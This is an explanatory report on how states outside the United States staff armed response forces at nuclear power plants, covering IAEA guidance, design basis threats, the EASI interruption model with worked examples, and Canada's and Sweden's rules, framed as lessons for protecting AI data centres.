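# Armed Response Forces at Civil Nuclear Plants outside the United States, and Their Lessons for AI Data Centres

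## Guards, response forces and the threats they are built for

A nuclear power plant holds so much radioactive material that a successful attack could force people out of the surrounding region for years. States that license such plants therefore want armed people who can reach an attacker in time. Some states leave this job to the company or public body that runs the plant (the operator), while others give it to a police force or to soldiers. States would face the same choice for the data centres that train or hold the most capable AI models if they decided that those sites needed armed protection.

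Armed personnel are one part of a physical protection system, which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect, delay and respond to an attack. Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes guidance on nuclear security.

### Theft and sabotage

The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a 2018 guide for governments, sets two aims for physical protection: preventing the unauthorized removal of nuclear material that could be used in a bomb, and preventing sabotage with unacceptable radiological consequences. Plant owners have other concerns too, and a state may also want to protect a plant because its grid depends on it. The IAEA offers no advice on protecting plants for the sake of the grid, and it covers theft for a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material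 without a nuclear explosion, in separate guidance.

To protect against theft, the IAEA sorts nuclear material into categories by how hard it would be to make a bomb from it. Category I, which requires the strictest protection, starts at 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to well under 10%. Their fresh fuel never rises above Category III, however much a plant stores, because a thief would need an enrichment plant to make it usable in a weapon.

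Used fuel contains plutonium, typically around 1% of its weight, because irradiation in a reactor converts some of the uranium. Plants usually store enough used fuel to exceed the 2 kg plutonium threshold many times over, so on quantity alone it would belong in Category I. The IAEA's table puts it in Category II because it is so radioactive. At the dose rate required for the lower category (1 gray per hour at one metre, without shielding), a person trying to handle the fuel would begin to suffer serious health effects in less than an hour. But the IAEA warns governments against relying too heavily on radiation to deter theft. Some attackers have shown they are willing to die, and the radiation weakens as the fuel ages.

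Someone stealing plutonium from a power reactor would have to carry off heavy, dangerous fuel and then extract the plutonium chemically. A saboteur could cause a radioactive release without touching the fuel, by disabling enough of the cooling equipment, because the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long after the reactor shuts down. Power reactors are therefore mainly sabotage targets. The main exception is a plant that keeps fresh mixed oxide fuel, which typically contains around 7% plutonium and can put the store in Category I until the fuel goes into the reactor.

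Armed responders need different strategies for theft and sabotage. A thief has to get out with the material, so the defenders can still succeed after the material is taken by stopping it from leaving the site, a strategy the IAEA calls containment. Containment does not work against sabotage, because the harm is done once the attackers finish their work inside. The defenders must either keep them from reaching the target (denial of access) or stop them before they finish (denial of task). A police unit that surrounds the building and waits for the attackers to come out could therefore stop a theft but not sabotage.

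### Who is a guard and who is a response force

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) defines a guard as a person responsible for patrolling, monitoring, assessing, escorting people or transports, controlling access or providing the initial response. The definition does not require guards to be armed. Response forces are people, on or off the site, who are armed and suitably equipped and trained to counter an attempted theft or an act of sabotage.

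By the IAEA's definitions, a response force must be armed, but guards need not be. A state could leave every guard at its plants unarmed and still have a response force, provided that armed people came from somewhere else. It could also arm and train some of the guards to do both jobs. The number of guards at a plant therefore does not indicate its armed strength.

The definition of a response force does not specify who employs it or where it is based, so a unit in the nearest town can qualify as readily as one inside the fence. Whether the unit in town could arrive soon enough depends on what happens between the first alarm and the end of the attack.

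### One intrusion, from the outer fence inwards

In an invented case, three people come to a plant at night to wreck equipment in a building near its centre. They climb the outer fence, which has no sensors, and nobody notices. The fence slows them down, but this doesn't help the defenders, because nobody is on the way yet.

A sensor at a second fence sets off an alarm. An officer in the central alarm station, the permanently staffed room that receives such signals, checks the camera picture, sees three people rather than an animal, and calls the response force. Detection is complete only when someone has assessed the alarm, because the response force does not move until then.

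After detection, the attackers still have to get through the second fence, cross open ground and force locked doors, and each obstacle gives the defenders more time to respond. Delay before detection doesn't help the defenders, so a designer would rather put a sensor in front of a strong wall than behind it.

Meanwhile, a nearby guard may keep the intruders in sight and report where they are heading, without trying to fight them. If enough members of the response force reach the right place before the attackers have finished, they have achieved interruption. Neutralization comes afterwards, when the responders gain control of the attackers or make them give up. A team can arrive in time and still be too weak to do this.

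Delay and response can partly substitute for each other. In the IAEA's example, an operator could propose a system that delays attackers only briefly, and make up for it with a rapid and effective response. Conversely, a force that has to drive to the plant needs stronger doors and walls to hold the attackers until it arrives.

The fences and doors in the story mark the edges of areas that lie one inside another:

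- The **limited access area** is the outermost. The operator controls who enters it, but it may hold nothing more sensitive than offices and a car park.
- The **protected area** lies inside it, behind a physical barrier with further security measures. It contains the possible sabotage targets, along with any Category I or II material.
- A **vital area** lies inside the protected area and holds equipment or material whose sabotage could lead, directly or indirectly, to a serious radioactive release. A plant can have several.

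(Where a site uses or stores Category I material, the IAEA adds an "inner area" for it within the protected area. Most power plants have no need of one.)

The word "indirectly" means that a pump or an electrical cabinet containing no radioactive material may still belong in a vital area, if its loss would leave the fuel without cooling. The three intruders entered the limited access area unseen, set off the alarm at the edge of the protected area, and still had the doors of a vital area ahead of them.

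An insider with a valid pass and a reason to be in the building sets off no alarm at the fence and meets few of the barriers. According to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, nearly every theft or sabotage case with known details involved insiders. One such case was the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium, where investigators never identified the perpetrator. Against insiders, vetting and rules that keep anyone from working alone probably matter more than the speed of an armed team.

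### The design basis threat

The state decides which attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, because the operator has neither the threat intelligence nor the authority to do so. It describes these attackers, both outsiders and insiders, in an official document called the design basis threat. Defending against thirty people with explosives would require different walls and a different response force than defending against three people on foot.

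It starts from a broader threat assessment. Intelligence services, police, the military, customs and other agencies pool what they know about who might attack, why, and with what capabilities. A competent authority, the public body the state has put in charge, then turns that assessment into a specification to design against. Under IAEA guidance, the assessment should cover insiders and attacks on computer systems as well as armed intruders. It should also consider stand-off attacks, such as firing a portable missile or deliberately crashing an aircraft, which don't require the attacker to get past a fence. The state decides which kinds of stand-off attack the operator must plan for.

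The IAEA says the probability of an attack is very hard to quantify and suggests that it may be enough to assume someone will certainly try. Planners then assess conditional risk, which is how likely an attempt by the attackers described in the design basis threat is to succeed and how bad the result would be. This assessment depends heavily on the design basis threat. If the attackers it describes are too weak, a plant can pass every test and still be badly protected.

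Governments keep the document secret because anyone who read it would learn what size and kind of attack a plant can defeat, and could plan a stronger one. It also draws on intelligence that the agencies do not want to expose. This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the most important number in the system. They can learn that a state posts armed police at its plants, for example, but not whether there are enough of them for the attack the state plans against.

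The operator usually has to know part of the threat. The IAEA describes two ways to regulate, which states can combine. Under a performance-based approach, the state shares the relevant part of the threat and sets a standard of effectiveness, and the operator designs a system to meet it. Under a prescriptive approach, the state lists the measures it wants and can keep the threat secret. The prescriptive approach is simpler to run and inspect, but the state is at fault if the operator installs everything on the list and the list proves inadequate. For plants whose sabotage could cause a serious radioactive release, the IAEA wants the state to base its requirements on a design basis threat whichever approach it takes.

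This sets the boundary between the operator's responsibilities and the state's, at least on paper. The operator writes a security plan, the competent authority approves it, and following it becomes a condition of the licence. The operator has the prime responsibility for putting the protection in place, while the state defines the threat, inspects the site and accepts the remaining risk. An attack stronger than the design basis threat is the state's responsibility, because the licence doesn't require the operator to prepare for it. The clearest example is an attack by another country's armed forces, which has traditionally been outside the scope of the IAEA's guidance. However, NTI argues that attacks on nuclear plants in recent armed conflicts have made it impossible to plan for non-state terrorists alone.

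In practice the boundary is less clear, because many states supply the response force even for attacks well within the design basis threat. The operator's job is then to detect the attackers, delay them and raise the alarm, and the outcome depends on a force it does not employ or command.

### What binds a state

The IAEA's guidance is not law, and states are free not to follow it. The IAEA says that "should" in these documents indicates an international consensus that states need to take the measure or an equivalent one. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, traces the recommendations back to 1972. Specialists have known them by their document number, INFCIRC/225, since 1975. The current version is the fifth revision, which the IAEA published in 2011.

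The binding treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. In 2005 states agreed an Amendment that extended it to material in domestic use and storage and to the protection of nuclear facilities against sabotage, but the Amendment entered into force only in May 2016, according to the Stanley Center (2019), an American policy organisation. Energy Jobline (2025) put the Convention's membership at 165 parties, of which 138 had also joined the Amendment. That leaves 27 parties with no duty under the Amendment to protect their plants from sabotage.

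The Amendment's first fundamental principle is that responsibility for a physical protection regime within a State "rests entirely with that State". The principles require a legal framework, a competent authority and protection that reflects the current threat, but they leave the means to each government. INFCIRC/225 gives detailed guidance on how to meet the treaty's obligations.

A country that buys its nuclear fuel abroad may be bound by security recommendations that the IAEA itself calls voluntary. Under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the United States will export nuclear material only to countries whose physical security is at least comparable to those recommendations. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper on the Australian foreign ministry's website, explains that some bilateral agreements go further and make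 INFCIRC/225 the required standard for whatever material the supplier delivers.

The IAEA is also revising the text. It began a review in 2019, according to an IAEA planning document (2024), and presented a first draft to member states in October 2025 at its *Technical Meeting on the Revision of Top Tier Nuclear Security Series Publications*.

Neither the treaty nor the guidance specifies who should carry the weapons. The IAEA asks only that states record clear lines of responsibility, especially where a body other than the operator provides the armed response. States have developed four arrangements. In Canada, plant operators employ their own armed response forces. France and Spain station units of their gendarmerie, a police force with military status, at nuclear plants. The United Kingdom has a dedicated police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, for its civil nuclear sites. Belgium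 sent soldiers to its plants in 2016 and has also used its federal police to protect them.

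## How fast and how strong the response must be

Company guards, gendarmes, police officers and soldiers can all meet the IAEA's recommendations if enough of them reach the attackers in time and can stop them. The IAEA does not specify a number of responders or a response time. Each state has to work these out for each plant, based on the attackers described in its design basis threat and the walls, sensors and roads at the site.

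### What the IAEA asks for

The IAEA recommends in INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (2011) that sites have guards and response forces 24 hours a day if they hold Category I or II material or if sabotage there could cause a serious radioactive release. The sabotage criterion covers power reactors even when all their fresh fuel is in Category III. The response should be quick and effective enough to stop attackers before they complete a theft or sabotage.

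The IAEA also recommends random patrols of the protected area. According to its 2018 guide, it is good practice for patrols to cover the whole perimeter several times a shift, at unpredictable times. Guards on patrol can notice an intruder the sensors missed and check that the fences are intact and the gates locked. If a sensor fails, guards can also watch that stretch of fence until someone repairs the sensor.

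Revision 5 sets no minimum number of responders and no maximum response time, and it does not recommend a particular employer. Fixed numbers would suit few plants. For example, ten responders might be plenty against the attackers one state plans for but too few against those another plans for. A five-minute response would be too late if attackers could wreck the equipment in four. But without fixed numbers, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a state has followed the recommendation, because the design basis threat is secret.

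The IAEA's transport advice is the only place where it explicitly encourages states to arm their guards, and it asks for compensating measures if those guards are unarmed. It makes no such request for guards at a plant, probably because the response force there is armed by definition and can wait nearby, whereas a convoy may be far from help and has no walls to slow attackers.

According to the IAEA, states differ in who provides the response force mainly because their laws differ on who may use force and arrest suspects. In some states, the operator has to rely on the state for armed responders. In others, it supplies both the guards and the response force, using its own staff or contractors, and remains fully responsible for making sure they do their jobs. Outside police may still help during a severe attack, under written arrangements with the operator.

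The IAEA expects responders, whoever employs them, to interrupt and neutralize the attackers described in the design basis threat. Interruption begins when someone alerts the response force, but it is not complete when the force reaches the site. Police at the main gate have not interrupted an attack if the attackers are already inside a building on the far side of the site.

The IAEA says that to neutralize attackers reliably, a response force needs to be superior to them in numbers, equipment, training or some combination of these. A small team could therefore be strong enough if it were much better trained and equipped than the attackers.

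### What the next revision may change

The revision of INFCIRC/225 will probably not add a headcount or a time limit. According to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the plan for the new text, the changes should be "limited" and mostly involve adding or editing individual sentences and paragraphs. The plan's list of subjects that may need new wording includes insiders, computer security, emerging threats and the overlap between safety and security, but not guards or response forces.

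The IAEA has good reason to be cautious because many states refer to INFCIRC/225 in their own laws and regulations. For example, an American export regulation on FindLaw cites Revision 5 by number and date, so the United States would probably have to amend it when Revision 6 appears.

Under the IAEA's provisional timetable, drafting continues until February 2027, member states comment between July and October 2027, and the IAEA publishes Revision 6 in the second quarter of 2029. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body, also put the revision at the drafting stage in its *Chair's report* (2025), which summarises an IAEA committee meeting.

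In its February 2026 paper, NTI proposes that the IAEA go further and use the guides beneath INFCIRC/225 to set a baseline threat for every nuclear power plant. The baseline would include a well-placed insider and a modest group of well-trained, well-armed outsiders who operate as more than one team and may be working with the insider. It would also cover drones, cyberattacks and plausible tactics that nobody has yet used. A state that adopted this baseline would need a response force able to fight in two places at once, possibly while an insider helped the attackers.

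NTI also proposes that states monitor threats continuously, and that each design basis threat include whatever attackers have already done in that country or nearby. This would make it harder for a state to base its response force on an outdated design basis threat. But NTI does not want INFCIRC/225 to become too prescriptive, because laws, resources and threats differ between countries.

NTI also wants INFCIRC/225 to recommend peer review, in which a state invites foreign experts to examine its nuclear security. This would partly address the problem of secrecy. The IAEA's physical protection advisory service already organizes such visits, but NTI reports that only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities have requested one in the past five years.

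### The four probabilities

To stop an attack, the defenders have to detect the attackers, get word to the response force, bring enough responders to the right place in time, and win. The chance of doing all four is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

**Effectiveness = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(arrival in time) × P(neutralization)**

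The result cannot be higher than the lowest of the four, so even a very strong response force is of little use at a plant whose sensors miss half of all intruders.

The standard method for calculating the first three is EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett presented it in *EASI* (1977) at Sandia Laboratories, a US government laboratory. It was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator, and a notice signed by Saul Levine for the US nuclear regulator lists a guide to using it on three Hewlett-Packard models.

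EASI covers one sequence of actions along one path. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, defines the probability of an alarm as the probability of detection times the probability of communication to the response force. The probability of interruption is that figure times the probability that the force responds in time, given an alarm.

EASI estimates only the probability of interruption, so a planner needs another method to estimate neutralization. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) describes later software that calculates both the probability of interruption and the probability that the security system wins.

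**Detection** depends on the sensor, the signal to the central alarm station and the officer's assessment. If each worked 97% of the time (an invented figure), the probability of detection would be about 0.91. Operators can estimate this probability by testing the sensors and the staff.

**Communication** means that the response force receives an accurate message quickly. The IAEA recommends at least two separate voice links between the alarm station and the response force, preferably along different physical routes, so that an attacker can't cut both at one point. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had an 80% chance of surviving an attack. If the links failed independently, at least one would survive 96% of the time. The IAEA also advises choosing alarm station officers from the guards or the response force, because they are more likely to know the contingency plan, which sets out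 the agreed actions for responding to an attack.

**Arrival in time** depends on a race between the attackers and the responders, which the worked example below calculates.

**Neutralization** is the hardest of the four to estimate because planners can't repeat real gunfights hundreds of times, as they can timed drives or sensor tests. Simulations help, although the IAEA warns that they can miss practical aspects of a response. A figure such as 0.8 for neutralization is therefore less reliable than the same figure for detection.

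### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. After the alarm station detects them, attackers at a plant need an average of 9 more minutes to wreck their target. An on-site response force reaches them an average of 5 minutes after detection, while the nearest suitable police unit takes 19.

On average, the on-site force arrives in time to stop the attackers and the police do not, but neither result is certain because the attackers' and responders' times both vary. For example, a door may give way sooner than the designer expected, or the responders may be at the far end of the site.

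Suppose that the two times are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, equal to 30% of its average. If attacks take 9 minutes on average, the standard deviation is 2.7 minutes, and about two-thirds of attacks would take between 6.3 and 11.7 minutes.

The defenders' margin is the delay minus the response time, and they are in time whenever it is above zero. The average margin is the difference between the two averages. To find its standard deviation, square the two standard deviations, add them and take the square root:

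- **On-site force:** the average margin is 9 − 5 = 4 minutes, with a standard deviation of √(2.7² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.1 minutes.
- **Off-site police:** the average margin is 9 − 19 = −10 minutes, with a standard deviation of √(2.7² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.3 minutes.

The on-site force has a 0.90 chance of arriving in time, because its average margin is about 1.3 standard deviations above zero. The police have only a 0.06 chance, because their average margin is about 1.6 standard deviations below zero.

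Now suppose that the probability of detection is 0.9, communication 0.95 and neutralization 0.8:

- **On-site force:** 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62
- **Off-site police:** 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.06 × 0.8 ≈ 0.04

Sending stronger police would hardly help. Even if they won every fight they reached in time, effectiveness would rise only from 0.04 to 0.05, because they would still arrive too late for nearly all of them.

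The on-site force does much better, but more than a third of attacks would still succeed. Even if responders always arrived in time, effectiveness would be only 0.68, and any further improvement would have to come from better detection, communication or neutralization.

If the officer in the alarm station took an extra minute to decide that the alarm was real, the attackers would have 8 minutes of work left instead of 9 when the response began. The on-site force's chance of arriving in time would then fall from 0.90 to about 0.86.

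In the example, the operator has only one chance to detect the attackers. Suppose the operator adds another sensor deeper inside the plant, also with a 0.9 chance of detection, at a point where the attackers have only 4 minutes of work left. The second sensor matters only in the one attack in ten that the outer sensor misses, and the on-site force then has a 0.30 chance of arriving in time. Overall effectiveness rises from 0.62 to about 0.64. A late alarm can still be useful for calling the emergency services or limiting the damage, but it adds little to the chance of stopping the attack.

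### Barriers or people

The operator in the example could keep relying on the off-site police if it delayed attackers for about 34 minutes after detection, almost four times the plant's current delay. That would give the police a 0.90 chance of arriving in time. With a delay of only 19 minutes, the average response time, the police would arrive too late half the time.

With standard deviations of 30%, the delay has to be about 1.8 times the response time for the force to have a 0.90 chance of arriving in time. The table shows this chance for several combinations of times, which are again invented.

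| Delay after detection | Response in 5 minutes | Response in 10 minutes | Response in 19 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 minutes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 15 minutes | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 22 minutes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 34 minutes | more than 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A state could also station its police closer to the plant. If a unit were 10 minutes away, the plant would need to delay attackers for about 18 minutes to give the police a 0.90 chance of arriving in time. That delay might be realistic where 34 minutes is not.

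More predictable times would also reduce the delay needed. If both standard deviations were 10% of the average instead of 30%, barriers would need to hold attackers for about 23 minutes rather than 34 when the police are 19 minutes away. A site may therefore manage with weaker barriers if the operator tests them thoroughly and the police practise the route. But more careful measurement can also show that the average was too optimistic.

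The calculation also depends on the type of attack. Suppose thieves at the same plant needed 9 minutes to reach nuclear material and another 12 to carry it off the site. The police would have 21 minutes to catch them, and their chance of arriving in time would be about 0.59 instead of 0.06. Saboteurs do not need to leave, so the police would gain no extra time against them.

The strongest argument for barriers is that they work at all hours without adding to payroll. Designers can also put barriers close to a vital area, where many possible paths meet, so that one strong door slows attackers from several directions. The IAEA suggests using several types of barrier, because attackers then need more tools and skills as well as more time.

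Barriers would have to provide thirty-four minutes of delay on every credible path to every vital area, and adding that much to an existing plant might mean rebuilding parts of it. Heavy doors can also hinder staff who need to reach a pump or valve in an emergency. A wall that holds for half an hour against hand tools may fall quickly to explosives.

Responders can change their plan and move to wherever the attackers are. The IAEA notes that guards and responders can also add to the delay if they are well positioned, armed and protected. But they are expensive, and each is a potential insider with a weapon and knowledge of the plant's defences.

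NTI's paper gives an example of how a protective force can fail from within. In 2017 a guard at the Nevada National Security Site, an American government facility, reported sexual harassment, a sexual assault during training, and reprisals for speaking out. NTI argues that people who attack each other cannot trust each other enough to defeat a dangerous opponent. In the formula, this would reduce neutralization, but counting the people on duty would not reveal it.

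### How many people a permanent post takes

A response force has to be as strong at 3 a.m. on a public holiday as on a weekday afternoon. A year has 8,760 hours. If a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them after leave, sickness and training (an illustrative figure), then:

8,760 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 5.2

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees. A hypothetical team of eight responders would therefore need about 41, not counting managers or instructors. Staffing the officer's post in the central alarm station takes about five more, as does each permanently staffed gate.

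These totals explain much of the appeal of relying on outside police, who do other work when nobody is attacking the plant. If each person cost 100,000 a year (an invented figure, in any currency), the eight-person team would cost about 4.1 million a year, or 164 million over 40 years without inflation. The operator could compare this with the cost of building and maintaining barriers that add 25 minutes of delay.

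A calculation that assumes a five-minute response should count only people who can drop what they are doing and reach the attackers within five minutes. Counting ordinary guards as part of the team could save money, and it can work if they have the right weapons and training, but a guard who is searching a vehicle or escorting a contractor may not be able to leave at once.

The calculation also makes no allowance for a crisis. If illness reduced each person's working year to a hypothetical 1,500 hours, the same eight posts would need about 47 people instead of 41. NTI wants operators and governments to plan for long disruptions, including staff shortages, because of their experience during the COVID-19 pandemic. An operator that hires exactly five people for each post may have to choose between long shifts and a weaker team.

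### What the calculation leaves out

EASI evaluates one path, but attackers can choose among many. Suppose a plant's defences have effectiveness scores of 0.75, 0.62 and 0.30 on three paths. The average is 0.56, but attackers who know the plant will take the path where the score is 0.30. Improving the best score from 0.75 to 0.90 would raise the average without making the plant any safer against them.

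Planners can deal with this by repeating the calculation for every credible path. Snell and Bingham describe a program called SAVI that examined every possible path through a facility and listed the ten most vulnerable. This kind of analysis can find the weakest path only if someone has included it in the model. The IAEA also recommends a "balanced" design, in which different paths have comparable delays, so that attackers cannot gain much by choosing one over another.

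Attackers can also reduce the defenders' chances during an attack. They might stage a diversion at one fence while another team goes for the target, or block the road that the police need. If a diversion drew away enough of the on-site force to halve its chance of neutralizing the attackers, from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness in the worked example would fall from 0.62 to 0.31. The IAEA therefore suggests building on path analysis with scenarios in which the attackers defeat sensors or communications, or divert or kill part of the response force.

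The assumption that the two times are independent is also doubtful. Attackers who cut the power may both weaken the alarms and slow the responders. A snowstorm could blind the cameras and block the roads, although it might slow the attackers too. If attackers choose a night because conditions are bad, the probabilities that operators measured on ordinary days may be too high.

The IAEA says visible guards, lighting and barriers may deter some attackers, but it considers the effect difficult or impossible to measure. The formula leaves out deterrence, so it may understate the value of a visible response force. But visible guards are also easier to watch and attack.

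The model works least well for insiders. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt theft, in which an insider takes the material in one continuous series of actions, from a protracted theft, in which the insider takes small amounts over days or weeks. A planner can draw a timeline for an abrupt theft much as for an attack from outside. A protracted theft may have no single alarm to mark the start of the timeline, and the first sign may be a missing quantity in the plant's material accounts. By then the insider may have left the site, and even a response force five minutes away would have nobody to intercept.

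## Armed guards employed by the plant operator

In Canada the operator usually hires its own armed response force, as the operators of some French fuel-cycle sites do. The armed responders work for a business that has to control its costs, so the public depends on the regulator to set the standard and check that the operator meets it.

### From outside police to a force on site

Before September 2001, Canadian plants relied on outside police for an armed response. After the attacks in the United States that month, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the federal nuclear regulator, immediately told major nuclear facilities to tighten their security. The CNSC had already commissioned studies of plant security in late 1999 and 2000, and it commissioned more in 2002 and 2003, according to an archived page from the regulator.

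The CNSC's temporary orders required certain facilities to have an immediate armed response, according to *Regulations Amending the Nuclear Security Regulations* (2005), which proposed making the orders permanent law and appeared in the government's official journal, the Canada Gazette. The CNSC's *Backgrounder on Amendments to the Nuclear Security Regulations* describes the result as an armed force "available at all times" and capable of immediate and effective intervention. The Canada Gazette (2006) published the final amendments that September, including a legal definition of the "on-site nuclear response force".

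The amendments also replaced the "nuclear security guard" with the "nuclear security officer", who needs a higher security clearance. Under the transition rules in the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2000), existing guards had a year to get the clearance, and their employers had the same year to obtain certificates that the guards were physically and psychologically fit.

Canada replaced these regulations on 30 October 2025. The Canada Gazette's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025) contains the new rules and the CNSC's analysis of their costs and benefits. The consolidated text, the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025), was current to 26 May 2026 and listed no later amendment. Newly licensed plants must follow the new rules from the start, but plants that already had a licence remain under the old rules until the end of October 2027.

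### What the force has to be able to do

Canada requires an "effective intervention", meaning one that is timely and powerful enough to prevent theft or sabotage. This combines interruption and neutralization in a single test. Canada sets no minimum headcount or maximum response time.

The 2025 version is slightly more lenient about sabotage. The defenders must prevent sabotage that would endanger people's health or safety, but they may prevent or mitigate sabotage that would only "impact" health or safety. The CNSC plans to put the radiation thresholds that separate these two categories in its guidance documents.

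The requirement applies to "high-security sites", meaning sites with Category I or II material, including the used fuel at a working power plant. The CNSC counts 13 such sites, run by five operators. The Canadian Nuclear Association's *Safety and Security*, an industry summary, lists round-the-clock armed response forces among the main requirements at these sites.

To get a licence under the new rules, an operator must have a security plan that includes an analysis of the paths attackers might take, the response times, and the delay each barrier provides, with supporting data. The CNSC tells operators what the design basis threat is, and they have to design their security against it.

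Nuclear security officers patrol, control access, search people and vehicles, and watch intruders, which are most of the jobs the IAEA gives to guards. Only some of them belong to the response force. The operator must record which of its armed officers are members, so an officer can carry a gun without belonging to the force. Every member must be authorized to carry firearms in Canada, and trained and qualified to use them.

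The law allows operators to retain police officers or soldiers instead of using their own staff, provided that the officers or soldiers are permanently stationed at the site.

### Vetting, fitness and training

A nuclear security officer must be a Canadian citizen or permanent resident. Before authorizing an officer, the operator checks the person's criminal record, credit and last five years of personal history, and obtains a security assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. The operator checks credit because someone under financial pressure could be a security risk.

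The officer also needs three certificates. A doctor certifies that no medical condition would prevent the officer from doing the job, a fitness consultant certifies that they are physically able to do it, and a psychologist certifies that they are psychologically able. Staff who only operate the central alarm station do not need the fitness consultant's certificate.

Training covers first aid, the use of force, threats such as sabotage, and the plant's procedures. The operator must evaluate each person's knowledge and skill before granting the authorization, and training continues afterwards. The operator must run a security drill at least once every 30 days, and every officer with a role in the contingency plan must take part in one each quarter.

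An authorization can last five years, and the regulations require the three certificates only before the operator grants it, so an officer could become unfit while it is still valid. Other CNSC documents partly fill this gap. The CNSC's *Drug and alcohol testing requirements* (2021), a notice to the industry, refers to drug tests, including oral fluid tests, at high-security sites.

The CNSC's requirements for training, equipping and testing the force, including firearms qualifications, are in a separate document, REGDOC-2.12.1. Only people with a need to know may read it. Outsiders therefore cannot see, for example, how accurately a Canadian responder must shoot or how often that accuracy is tested.

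### Weapons, detention and shooting

To arm a guard, a Canadian plant operator must apply for that person to become a "CNSC-sponsored public agent", according to the CNSC's *Document History of REGDOC-2.12.1, High-Security Sites* (2018), the public summary of the restricted document. This status gives the guard access to firearms for work at the site, including weapons, devices and ammunition in the "prohibited" category. The summary does not specify models or calibres.

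The regulations list "apprehending and detaining intruders" among an officer's duties. They require training in the use of force, but their rules for high-security sites do not specify when an officer may shoot, which leaves that question to Canada's general criminal law. The regulations also mention peace officers separately from nuclear security officers, which suggests that being a nuclear security officer does not by itself give someone police powers.

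It is hard to write a rule for when guards may shoot to prevent sabotage. Suppose an intruder with no visible weapon is about to wreck a cooling pump. Nobody in the room is in danger, and whether anyone will be depends on other equipment and on what happens over the next few hours. A rule that allowed shooting only to stop an immediate threat to life might not cover this, but a looser rule could get a confused trespasser killed. Operators need to settle in advance, with their lawyers and the police, what officers should do, because an officer will have only seconds to decide.

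### Doing without an on-site force

The biggest change in 2025 is that an operator may now go without an on-site force. If it does, its other security measures must be able to ensure an effective intervention, and it must send the CNSC evidence of this at least 90 days before the site begins operating without the force. It must also arrange for enough trained and equipped responders to come from outside.

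Outside responders no longer have to be police officers. The new definition includes soldiers and anyone else capable of an effective intervention at the site. That wording could cover a private armed team based elsewhere.

The CNSC made the change largely for small modular reactors, which typically produce up to 300 megawatts and would struggle to pay for the security of a full-size plant. It estimates that a responder costs 143,000 Canadian dollars a year, based on a wage of $52 an hour plus vacation pay and overheads. It assumes that each permanently staffed post needs about five people, so a post would cost roughly $715,000 a year.

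Industry representatives told the CNSC that a small reactor with security built into its design, and with outside responders, could operate with five fewer posts. This would cut 25 people and save about $3.6 million a year per reactor. Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power, which run Canada's largest nuclear plants, were among the four organizations that supplied estimates for proposed small reactors, but the CNSC does not break down staffing or cost by company. At the CNSC's rates, the hypothetical eight-person team from the previous section would cost about $5.7 million a year.

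The CNSC expects the new rules to bring $221.5 million in discounted benefits between 2025 and 2036, including $196.8 million from reduced security staffing. The largest cost, $76.6 million, is for better protection of vital areas. In effect, Canada is letting operators replace security staff with barriers. However, existing plants bear most of the costs, while the savings come from reactors that companies have not yet built. If they build few or none, the CNSC calculates that the rules will cost $101.1 million more than they save, not counting any reduction in the risk of an attack.

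### Sweden's change to armed guards

Swedish operators asked for armed responders years before the regulator required armed guards. The Local's *Nuclear plant heads propose armed security* (2010) reported that the heads of the Ringhals, Oskarshamn and Forsmark plants wrote to the environment ministry in June 2010 to propose an armed rapid reaction force. They wanted the force to have enough people and weapons to match a group of saboteurs, which would have required changes to the law.

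The guards at all three plants began carrying firearms on 4 February 2017, when new licence conditions from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, the nuclear regulator, came into force. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, these required armed guards and round-the-clock control of the perimeter with dogs. The regulator attributed the new conditions partly to "the changed state of international security", and one of its managers said the plants had already taken some measures on their own.

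A spokesman for OKG, which operates Oskarshamn, gave a similar explanation in The Local's *Armed guards to patrol Sweden's nuclear sites* (2017) and said there was no specific threat to any Swedish plant. Sweden therefore armed its guards in response to a general change in the threat, whereas Canada had acted after a major attack in a neighbouring country.

The operator remains responsible for guarding the plant. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *SSMFS 2022:3* (2022), an amendment to its rules on physical protection, requires the licence holder to keep a supervisor and specially trained staff present at all times. Arming guards is different from creating the reaction force that the plant heads had proposed.

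### What the operator can do better

Responders employed by the operator know the plant, and one organization controls the whole defence. These are better arguments for an operator's own force than the usual one, speed, because gendarmes or soldiers stationed inside the same fence would be just as fast.

Nuclear security officers work at the plant every day, so they learn which doors stick and which corridors are blocked during maintenance. Canada requires only one visit a year from outside responders. A police unit stationed at the plant could also learn its layout, but it would keep losing that knowledge if its members rotated to other duties.

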